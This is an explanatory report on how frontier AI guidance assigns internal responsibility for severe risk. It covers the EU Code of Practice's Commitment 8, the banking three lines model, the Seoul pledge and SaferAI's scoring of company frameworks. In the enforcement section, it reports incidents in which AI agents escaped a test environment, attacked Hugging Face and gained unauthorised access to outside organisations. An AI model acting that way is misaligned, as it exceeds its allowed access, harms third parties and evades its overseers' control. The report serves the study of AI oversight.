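# Who answers for frontier AI risk inside a company: responsibility and oversight duties in frontier safety guidance

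## Why guidance for frontier developers assigns named roles

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Since 2024 governments, groups of experts and non-profit organisations have published guidance on how these companies should handle the most severe risks from their models. Much of it covers how the company should organise itself: which executive owns a risk, whose job is to challenge that executive, who checks the work of both, and which body oversees them all.

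The frontier moves as models improve, so definitions of frontier AI refer to the best models of the day. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of a pledge by sixteen companies, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that covers severe risks. Under the Code, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models; it has a significant impact on the EU market; and that impact can spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on the model. The Code names four such risks: help with chemical,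 biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it assesses and limits risks of this kind. The Code calls this document a Safety and Security Framework.

### The people who gain from release

Under a safety framework, the developer itself chooses the level of risk it will tolerate, tests its model against that level and decides whether to go ahead. Outsiders may advise or run their own tests, but under both the Seoul pledge and the EU Code, the company that built a new model makes the first judgement on it.

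The people best placed to give that verdict usually have a stake in it. A head of research or product knows the model better than almost anyone, but also has a career, a team and often a shareholding that benefit if the model is released. This can bias even an honest person's judgement. They can rerun a test that gave a borderline result, read an ambiguous threshold generously, or count a half-finished safeguard as finished, and each step will look reasonable to someone who already wants to release the model.

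For AI companies, this case rests mostly on inference from incentives, but the incentives are strong. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that major models are released roughly every 110 days. Such racing, they argue, can speed up deployment and reduce investment in safety, and rivalry between the United States and China adds to the pressure. The EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk, which is about a quarter of the time between releases. Anyone responsible for a launch date therefore has a standing reason to want testing kept short.

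Outside testing solves only part of this problem. Independent groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular test particular models for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, and skill at cyberattacks. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance also covered a company's governance, organisational controls or compliance with its own safety framework. Weak access controls and flawed safety processes can make a catastrophe more likely whatever the model's test results. Outside checks also mostly miss the period when developers use new models internally before release.

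Naming roles is a modest remedy because it leaves the incentive to release intact. It determines who has to answer for the judgement to release, and whether anyone other than the person who wants the release has a duty to look for reasons against it. If nobody has that duty, any employee may object, but each has a reason to leave it to someone else, because objecting to a launch is risky for the person who does it.

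### The management body and its two functions

Companies differ in legal form, so the term "the board" will fit some of them badly. The EU Code therefore uses "the management body", a term familiar from European company and banking rules.

The EU's banking directive defines a management body as the body or bodies, appointed under national law, with power to set an institution's strategy, objectives and overall direction (*Article 3 Definitions*, 2020). It also oversees and monitors management decision-making, and includes the people who effectively direct the business. When it acts as overseer, it is called the management body "in its supervisory function". An amendment of 31 May 2024 also defined the management body in its management function, as the body in its role of directing the institution (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)663*, 2024). A published answer from the EBA, the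 EU's banking authority, quotes a plainer version of this distinction, under which some members take decisions, others oversee the decision-making, and all members bear ultimate responsibility for the institution.

The Code's glossary, in the copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, includes an executive function and a supervisory function. A function here is a job, and one body can do both. National law determines whether different people within one body perform them or whether the body has distinct parts. A German stock corporation, for example, has a management board and a separate supervisory board. An American corporation normally has a single board of directors, which appoints the officers who run the company.

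Under the banking directive, senior management runs an institution day to day and answers to the management body. The Code instead assigns both strategy and day-to-day management to the management body's executive function. This difference matters for American firms. A head of research at a San Francisco company usually has no board seat, but the Code seems intended to count such executives as part of the management body. The wording fits this reading awkwardly, because the glossary also describes that body as a corporate organ appointed under national law.

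Separating management from oversight achieves little if one person dominates both. *Directive 2013/36/EU* bars the chair of a bank's management body in its supervisory function from also being chief executive, unless the bank justifies the arrangement and the authorities permit it. The Code's definition of a management body does not include this restriction. The omission matters in practice because several frontier developers have founders who run the company and also sit on the board that oversees them.

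### The three lines model

Banks faced the same conflict of interest long before AI companies did. They usually handle it with the three lines model, which separates the people who take a risk from those who challenge them and from those who audit both.

At a bank that lends to small businesses, a loan officer finds customers, estimates whether they will repay, and proposes loans. She earns more when she lends more. She and her managers are the first line, and they own the risk, meaning that they answer for loans that go bad. The bank's risk department is the second line, and its staff earn no commission on lending. They question the officer's estimates, monitor whether the first line stays within its lending limits, and watch for too many of the bank's loans depending on the same industry. The internal auditors, who neither lend nor manage the lending risk, are the third line. Some months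 later, they check a sample of files to see whether the first line respected its limits and whether the risk department actually challenged anything. They report their findings to the board, which oversees all three lines.

Bank rulebooks describe much the same arrangement. Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *HC-6.4.6*, business units manage risk within assigned limits and are accountable for identifying, assessing and controlling it, while support functions such as risk management, compliance and legal make sure that they have done so. People in the second and third lines also need protection, since a risk officer whom the head of lending could dismiss would be of little use. BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) summarises principles that require a chief risk officer to have independence, stature, resources and access to the board. Under those principles, the board or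 its risk committee must approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. Internal audit answers to the board and stays independent of the activities it audits.

The three lines model grew out of practice in finance. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a short history by a vendor of risk software, traces it to a 2003 paper in which the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, issued its own version in 2013. The Basel Committee, which writes standards for banking supervision worldwide, added the three lines to its governance principles in July 2015. Many British firms had adopted the model five years before the 2008 crisis, so it did not by itself keep banks from taking ruinous risks.

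The IIA's 2020 revision dropped the word "defence", and its announcement (IIA, 2020) classed the first two lines as management roles, with only internal audit giving independent assurance. This matters for AI companies because the second line consists of colleagues of the people it challenges, and both usually report to the same chief executive. The newest version, dated 8 July 2026 in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, is written mainly for boards. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged.

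Practitioners know the scheme's weaknesses. *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, warns that banks typically reward the first line for taking risk, and that the desk that brings in the profits will gradually win the risk managers over to its side. Risk managers who guard against this too zealously become too distant from the business to help it. The boundary between the second and third lines is also disputed. The IIA, the auditors' professional body, now accepts that a chief audit executive may take on second-line duties if the company adds safeguards. Protecht, which also has a stake in the dispute because it sells to risk departments, suspects the IIA of expanding its members' role.

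Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed the model for AI companies and later made a separate case for internal audit. Gomez and colleagues count his 2024 paper among the first to argue that internal audit could go beyond testing AI models and examine a developer's organisational risks. They also report the difficulties he foresaw: audits may conflict with fast release cycles, they require rare technical expertise, and auditors are hard to keep independent in a company that its founders still lead. Otherwise, the model is easy to adapt to AI companies. Research and product executives take the role of a bank's lending desk, an executive who doesn't ship products takes the role of its risk department, and the auditors' role stays the same. The EU Code's four responsibilities (ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight above them) follow nearly the same pattern.

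The analogy with banks is weak in two respects. A bank's second line can check the desk's optimism against long records of loans and defaults, but standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI are still at an early stage, as Gomez and colleagues note. A risk executive who disagrees with the head of research may have little to rely on beyond judgement. The board's incentives also differ. A bad loan costs the bank money, so directors who look after the bank's interests have reason to listen to the auditors. A systemic risk in the EU's sense falls largely on people outside the company, and directors may gain from a release that exposes others to harm. The three lines can correct a research team that is more eager to proceed than its company, but they help much less when the whole company is more eager than the public would want. It therefore matters who wrote the guidance and whether anyone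 can enforce it.

### Four families of texts

Any organisation that works with AI can use generic management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Four other kinds of text deal more directly with the developers of the most advanced systems. One kind is the risk management frameworks written by civil society organisations such as SaferAI, a French non-profit.

| Text | Date | Author | Addressees | Legal status |
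|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments, with the signatory companies | Sixteen companies at first; others joined later | Voluntary pledge |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | 10 July 2025 | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Voluntary way of meeting binding duties |
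| Civil-society frameworks | Various; SaferAI's is from 2025 | Non-profits and researchers | Frontier developers | None; advice only |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | February 2025, since revised as Version 2.0 | OECD, at the request of the G7 | Developers of advanced AI; now also deployers and other providers | Voluntary reporting |

The Seoul pledge is named after the summit where the two governments announced it. Its first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. The pledge names no body that can penalise a company for failing to meet it.

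CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, but the duties behind it are law. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with duties under Article 55 of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a company may decline to sign, but must then show by other appropriate means that it complies. According to the overview, the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, and models already on the market had until August 2027.

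The number of companies this covers is less certain than it appears from the table. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing effort. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter assuming it would bind about 5 to 15 providers. In an accompanying statement, they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission to narrow the scope. Their concern is especially relevant to roles, because a start-up would find a separate risk executive and an audit department much harder to afford than Google would.

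Under the Hiroshima framework, organisations disclose their own practices by answering questions that follow the eleven actions in a code of conduct from the G7's 2023 Hiroshima AI Process. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports from the first round. Version 2.0 invites a much wider range of organisations to take part, so an organisation that submits a report does not necessarily train frontier models.

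Civil-society frameworks have the least formal standing of the four families, and a developer can ignore them without legal penalty. Because they didn't need any company's signature, they could include a stricter separation of roles than companies would have accepted in a negotiated text. Only the Code is backed by a regulator, but the regulator enforces the Act's duties, which a company may meet with a different arrangement of roles from the Code's.

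## How the EU Code of Practice allocates responsibility for systemic risk

The EU Code's rules on internal roles are in Commitment 8, one of ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits companies that sign the chapter to defining who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation, giving those people suitable resources, and promoting a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1 lists specific steps for defining these responsibilities.

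### Four responsibilities across five levels

Measure 8.1 begins by defining four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks, including responding to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping with the risk processes and tracking them. Assurance means reporting to the overseeing body on whether those processes are adequate.

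The measure then lists five organisational levels, from the board to outside auditors, across which signatories must allocate these responsibilities. It ends by describing one arrangement, and a company that adopts it is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. The entries in this table come from that description, because the Code has no grid that matches responsibilities to levels.

| Responsibility | Supervisory function, or another independent body | Executive function | Operational teams | Internal assurance providers | External assurance providers |
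|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee, or one or more independent councils or boards | – | – | – | – |
| Ownership | – | Executives who also run core business such as research or products | Managers of particular research areas or products | – | – |
| Support and monitoring | – | At least one executive with no responsibility for that core business | – | – | – |
| Assurance | Receives the findings | – | – | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or sub-committee, backed by an audit function or equivalent | Added as appropriate |

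A dash means only that the described arrangement puts nobody in that position. Companies may still fill it, and often will. For example, the researchers who test a model for dangerous capabilities are an operational team, and many of them would work under the executive responsible for support and monitoring, but the Code mentions only the executive.

Executives hold two of the four responsibilities. The head of research owns the risk, and another executive monitors how the head of research handles it. Small and mid-sized companies may use simpler versions of every role except ownership.

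### What the presumption does

In law, a presumption lets proof of one fact count as proof of another, usually until someone shows otherwise. Here, it is fairly easy to check whether a company has the committee, the risk owners, the separate monitoring executive and the assurance provider. If it has all of them, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, should accept that the company has defined its responsibilities clearly. Commitment 8 does not specify what evidence would overturn the presumption, or whether it would be enough to show that the risk committee existed on paper but never met.

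A company that chooses a different arrangement does not automatically breach the measure, but it would have to show that someone holds each of the four responsibilities, that it has defined them clearly across all levels, and that their allocation suits its structure and complexity. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their risk processes and key decisions so that they can prove adherence if the AI Office asks, and these records would provide the evidence. Signatories must also be able to justify relying on a particular best practice or a more innovative method.

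Suppose that one person at a developer both runs research and monitors systemic risk. The developer cannot use the presumption, because under the described arrangement the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for core business that may produce systemic risk. It could still argue that it meets the general duty, for example because an outside council receives every test result directly and can question the research staff. One of the Code's recitals (introductory statements that guide interpretation) would help this argument a little, since it recognises alternative means that achieve equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently. But that recital deals mainly with technical innovation, and the developer would have to explain how a person can usefully monitor their own work.

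This ban on combining the two jobs appears only in the presumption. The two lists at the start of Measure 8.1 treat ownership and monitoring as separate responsibilities but do not require different people to hold them. The Code's strictest separation of roles is therefore a condition for an easier route to compliance, and a signatory can decline it if it is willing to argue that it complies anyway.

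The presumption also applies to only one measure of the Code, and Samwald and colleagues state at the outset that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. The Act itself gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers may rely on a code of practice until such a standard is published.

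### "As suitable" and "as appropriate"

Two qualifiers determine how much freedom Measure 8.1 leaves signatories. They must allocate the responsibilities "as suitable for" their governance structure and organisational complexity. They are presumed to fulfil the measure if they meet all four conditions "as appropriate for" the systemic risks from their models.

The Code needs some flexibility because it covers German corporations with two boards, American corporations with one, and divisions of very large technology groups. But the first qualifier depends on the company's existing structure, which its leaders chose. A founder who controls both the board and the research programme could argue that an independent risk committee does not suit the company's structure. If the AI Office accepted that argument, the duty to divide power would be weakest for the companies where it is most concentrated.

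The second qualifier concerns the risk, and it is stricter than it sounds. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a company can't call a cheaper arrangement appropriate if it leaves out something the risk makes necessary. A developer whose model could help an amateur build a biological weapon would need a stronger monitoring role than one whose model barely meets the definition of systemic risk. Another recital supports this reading, because in it signatories accept that the measures should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

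It is less clear how "as appropriate" fits with "all of the following", which comes right after it. The better reading is probably that a company needs all four elements but can adjust how elaborate each one is. On a more permissive reading, a company could skip an element it considered disproportionate and still claim the presumption. Reports of enforcement so far do not describe the AI Office taking a position on this.

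A company without internal auditors still needs someone to do their job. The five levels include internal and external assurance providers only "if available", so such a company does not have to allocate anything to internal auditors. But the first list requires internal assurance from every signatory, and the presumption requires an internal audit function "or equivalent". The company therefore has to persuade the AI Office that the person or team doing the auditors' job is an equivalent.

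### From the written role to the release decision

Other parts of the Code make Commitment 8 easier to check by requiring signatories to write down how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk, send this to the AI Office and account for what happened in practice.

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's Safety and Security Framework must contain "a description of how systemic risk responsibility is allocated" for assessment and mitigation. The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Confirming it means giving it the approvals that the company's own governance rules require, so the company chooses who signs it. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

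The second document is the Model Report, which covers a particular model. Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify its view that the systemic risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. It must state whether input from outside actors informed the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators' findings did. The company normally gives the AI Office the report by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send, without delay, an interim version that describes how it reached the decision.

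The AI Office can compare the responsibilities set out in the Framework with the actual decision described in the Model Report. For example, it can see if the Framework gives a risk committee a part in launches but the Model Report describes a choice by the chief executive alone. At least once a year after release, the company must also assess whether it has followed the Framework, and record any failures to do so and the reasons for them. It must do this sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework, or its adherence to it, has become inadequate.

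Risk owners also manage the response to serious incidents, so in practice they have to meet the Code's reporting deadlines. A signatory has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns of the model's involvement. A company that has not already settled who owns the risk could easily use up that time working out who is responsible.

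Still, these links depend on the company's description of its arrangement. Commitment 8 does not assign the decision to release a model to any of the four roles, give the monitoring executive a veto, or require the board committee to approve a launch. A company could follow the arrangement it described in full, record that its monitoring executive objected, and release the model anyway. It would then have to explain to the AI Office why it considered the risk acceptable, and its own records would include the objection.

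### Drafting and signatures

Drafting the chapter took nine months, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of March 2025 followed a review of comments on the second draft and was presented as the basis for the last round. Further comments were to be collected through a survey and workshops with providers, which gave the companies the text would apply to a direct chance to influence it. The third draft already limited the safety and security part to providers of models with systemic risk, and the final version of July 2025 kept that limit.

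Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were in the first group to sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page on the Code listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies have to follow Commitment 8.

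xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed the safety chapter alone. In a statement that The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes, it said that it supported AI safety but found other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Commitment 8 therefore applies to xAI as it does to OpenAI.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed noted that no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, and the September 2026 list did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Act still applies to these companies if they offer covered models in the EU.

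According to the European Commission, companies that sign the Code face less administrative burden and have more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other methods. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to receive lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, is free to design its own roles but must defend that design without relying on the Code.

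### The legal duty behind the Code

The binding rule is Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not mention risk committees or chief risk officers. Recital 114 of the Act supports Commitment 8 more directly, since it mentions "accountability and governance processes" as an example of risk management policy. But a recital only guides how courts and regulators read a law and creates no duty by itself.

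To fine a company for lacking a chief risk officer, the Commission would therefore have to argue that the company failed to assess or mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires, and that confused or conflicted responsibilities contributed to the failure. If the company had signed the Code, a breach of Commitment 8 would be useful evidence. If it had not, the Commission would have to show why the company's own arrangement was inadequate.

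The Commission's power to fine model providers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can first demand documents under Article 91. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider.

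The cash.ch article *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds 500 million euros, so a developer with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 300 million euros.

These powers are better suited to examining models than organisations. For models, Mondaq describes requests for information and technical evaluations; it mentions interviews and inspections of premises only for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Testing can show that a model helps with cyberattacks, but not whether anyone listened to the executive who warned about this. For that, the AI Office depends largely on documents that the company supplies.

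### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq dates them to Saturday 29 August. The later date may be that of the announcement, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

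The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than thirty companies. One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that Virkkunen later said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions, but Mondaq reports that more than thirty received the copyright questions. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

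The safety requests followed two incidents that summer. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a speech on 14 October in which Virkkunen described the requests as covering issues such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not mention who inside a company answers for the risk. The requests may touch on roles indirectly, but the regulator has publicly focused on containment and testing.

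Constantin reports that some lawyers doubt the Act covers the incidents, because they argue that its research exemption excludes model testing. The Code's recitals, by contrast, refer to managing risk throughout development, including before a model reaches the market. If the lawyers are right, signatories will have accepted responsibilities for a period in which the Commission has little power to enforce the Act against them.

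Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, but Virkkunen's later remarks suggest that the Commission had not opened formal investigations. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that the Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. By then it had received all the replies to its first safety requests and was analysing them. Three days later, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission always sends information requests first and could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware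 of what their own agents were doing.

That last remark is the closest the enforcement record comes to Commitment 8. A risk owner cannot manage the response to an incident that nobody has noticed, and an executive responsible for monitoring who learns of it from a journalist has not monitored well. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the November questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards. A company that answered the last question honestly would probably have to say who was in charge of the practices that failed.

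Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In November, several civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code in full, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, warns that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, such as those about computing power and test results, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. A company's description of its internal roles is also such a declaration, and outsiders would find it harder to verify than either of the letter's examples.

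## The 2024 Seoul pledge on internal accountability and what companies wrote in response

More than a year before the final EU Code appeared, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to decide who within each company is accountable for severe risk. The promise is a single sentence, Commitment VI of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and is so general that each company could largely decide for itself what the promise required. Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks, which show how they interpreted it.

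### Commitment VI, part by part

The pledge contains eight commitments. In the first five, companies promise to assess the risks from their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, plan mitigations, follow explicit processes when a model reaches a threshold, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. In Commitment VI, as archived by AGORA, they promise to adhere to the first five, "including by" setting up internal frameworks for accountability and governance, keeping these under continuous review, and giving people roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.

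The words "including by" make the governance arrangements a means to an end. A company with excellent committees would still break Commitment VI if it released a model whose risks exceeded its own threshold. A UK government press release described the agreement as committing companies to "ensuring accountable governance structures", which sounds like a firmer promise about the structures than the text contains.

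Each part of the sentence leaves the company a good deal of room:

- **Accountability and governance frameworks.** The pledge does not define these. They are presumably the internal rules on who decides and who answers for the decision, and they need not be the same document as the published safety framework.
- **Continuous review.** The pledge sets no interval and names no reviewer, so the managers who wrote the rules can also review them.
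- **Roles and responsibilities.** Someone must have them, but the pledge does not list any roles or require different people to hold them.
- **Sufficient resources.** The resources must be enough for the company to keep Commitments I to V, and the company judges what is enough.

A developer could put its head of research in charge of severe risk, give her two staff, and ask her to review the arrangement every year. A critic would find it hard to show that this breaks Commitment VI, even though she also runs the projects that create the risk. The arrangement would not match the one described in Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, because no executive outside the research business monitors her work. A signatory would have to show in some other way that it had met that measure.

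Commitment VI gives the board no duty, and it does not require an auditor or that the people who judge a model be independent of those who build it. The closest the pledge comes to an outside check is Commitment VIII, which asks companies to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing whether the company follows its own framework, so a company could answer that none are. Commitment VI also has no deadline. The pledge's only deadline is in its preamble, where companies undertake to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

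Commitment VII is more useful to an outsider. It requires companies to be publicly transparent about how they implement the first six commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Naming the executive responsible for severe risk seems unlikely to do either. A company whose published documents do not say who is responsible has therefore probably fallen short of Commitment VII, even if it has assigned the roles internally.

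### Who signed and who published

The number of signatories grew from sixteen to twenty just before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 that the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had joined.

Twelve of the twenty companies have published a framework for severe risks, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They are ten of the original sixteen, plus Magic and Nvidia. Six, including all three Chinese signatories, have published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. An older copy of the index records that, of the other two, IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung released a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

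Mistral's absence may soon matter less because it has signed the EU Code, which would require it to describe its roles to the AI Office if it had a model with systemic risk.

The pledge did not prompt all twelve frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI also had one before the Seoul summit. These two companies now have some of the most detailed governance provisions, so comparing signatories provides little evidence of what signing achieved.

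### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of the twelve documents. It scores each framework against 65 criteria taken from SaferAI's own model framework, which borrows from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The figures below come from a later revision of the study, which was first published in December 2025.

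The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The governance group covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to criteria they considered more important for managing risk.

A framework gets one of seven scores for each practice: 0% if it does not mention the practice, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps, 75% for substantial treatment, 90% for excellent treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than optional ones. For example, xAI's framework lists several steps that the company "may" take in an emergency, from notifying the police to shutting down a system. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% for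 escalation procedures because the list is fairly detailed but every step is discretionary.

One researcher first scored the companies on the governance criteria, and another scored them on the rest. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This helped the team score similar wording the same way across companies, but it does not show how closely an independent team would have agreed with the scores. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check them.

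They also acknowledge the study's limits. They scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well for hiring auditors who know too little to be useful. Scoring also involves judgement, especially between neighbouring steps such as 25% and 50%.

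The study also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came second on governance. The scorers were not necessarily lenient, since a framework written with the help of risk managers would naturally contain what risk managers look for. But that help makes G42 a poor example of what a company writes on its own.

Other assessments rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by an individual researcher, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. AI Lab Watch also considers what companies do outside their frameworks. SaferAI counted only commitments in the framework itself, and Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release.

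### Who is in charge, according to the frameworks

The median governance score is 20%, with Cohere lowest at 7% and Anthropic highest at 49%. The table lists these scores alongside what each framework says about who decides or oversees, based on passages that SaferAI and METR quote.

| Company | Governance score | Who decides or oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision |
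| G42 | 38% | A "Frontier AI Governance Board" of senior staff oversees frontier models |
| OpenAI | 35% | Leadership decides after advice from a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Microsoft | 25% | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, approve deployment |
| Nvidia | 23% | Separate risk teams can intervene in development schedules and launches |
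| Amazon | 21% | Senior leadership makes the go/no-go decision |
| Naver | 18% | The board or its risk management committee decides on risks that a working group raises |
| xAI | 16% | Unnamed "risk owners" are responsible for mitigating risks |
| Meta | 15% | An unspecified leadership team approves release |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework |
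| Magic | 10% | Engineers report breached thresholds to leadership and the board |
| Cohere | 7% | The chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist |

Differences of a few points mean little because the study's figures are slightly inconsistent. For example, G42's governance score appears as both 38% and 42%. The median of 20% leaves out companies that published nothing. It would fall to 11% if the eight signatories without a framework for severe risks counted as zero.

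The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) looks much more favourable at first sight. It checks the same twelve documents for nine elements and quotes the relevant passages without scoring them. It finds accountability in all twelve documents, but capability thresholds in only nine.

The two results are compatible because METR records whether an element is present, while SaferAI measures how fully a company treats it. METR's standard is easy to meet because it counts stated intentions to set up internal or external oversight. The passage METR quotes for Google DeepMind concerns telling governments about a dangerous model and does not mention who inside the company is responsible. The count of twelve out of twelve shows little more than that every company recognised accountability as a subject it had to cover.

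Another weakness is that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have accountability provisions but, on METR's reading, no capability thresholds. If a chief scientist has to decide whether a model is safe, but no stated level of capability would require them to say it isn't, it is difficult for them to fail in that responsibility.

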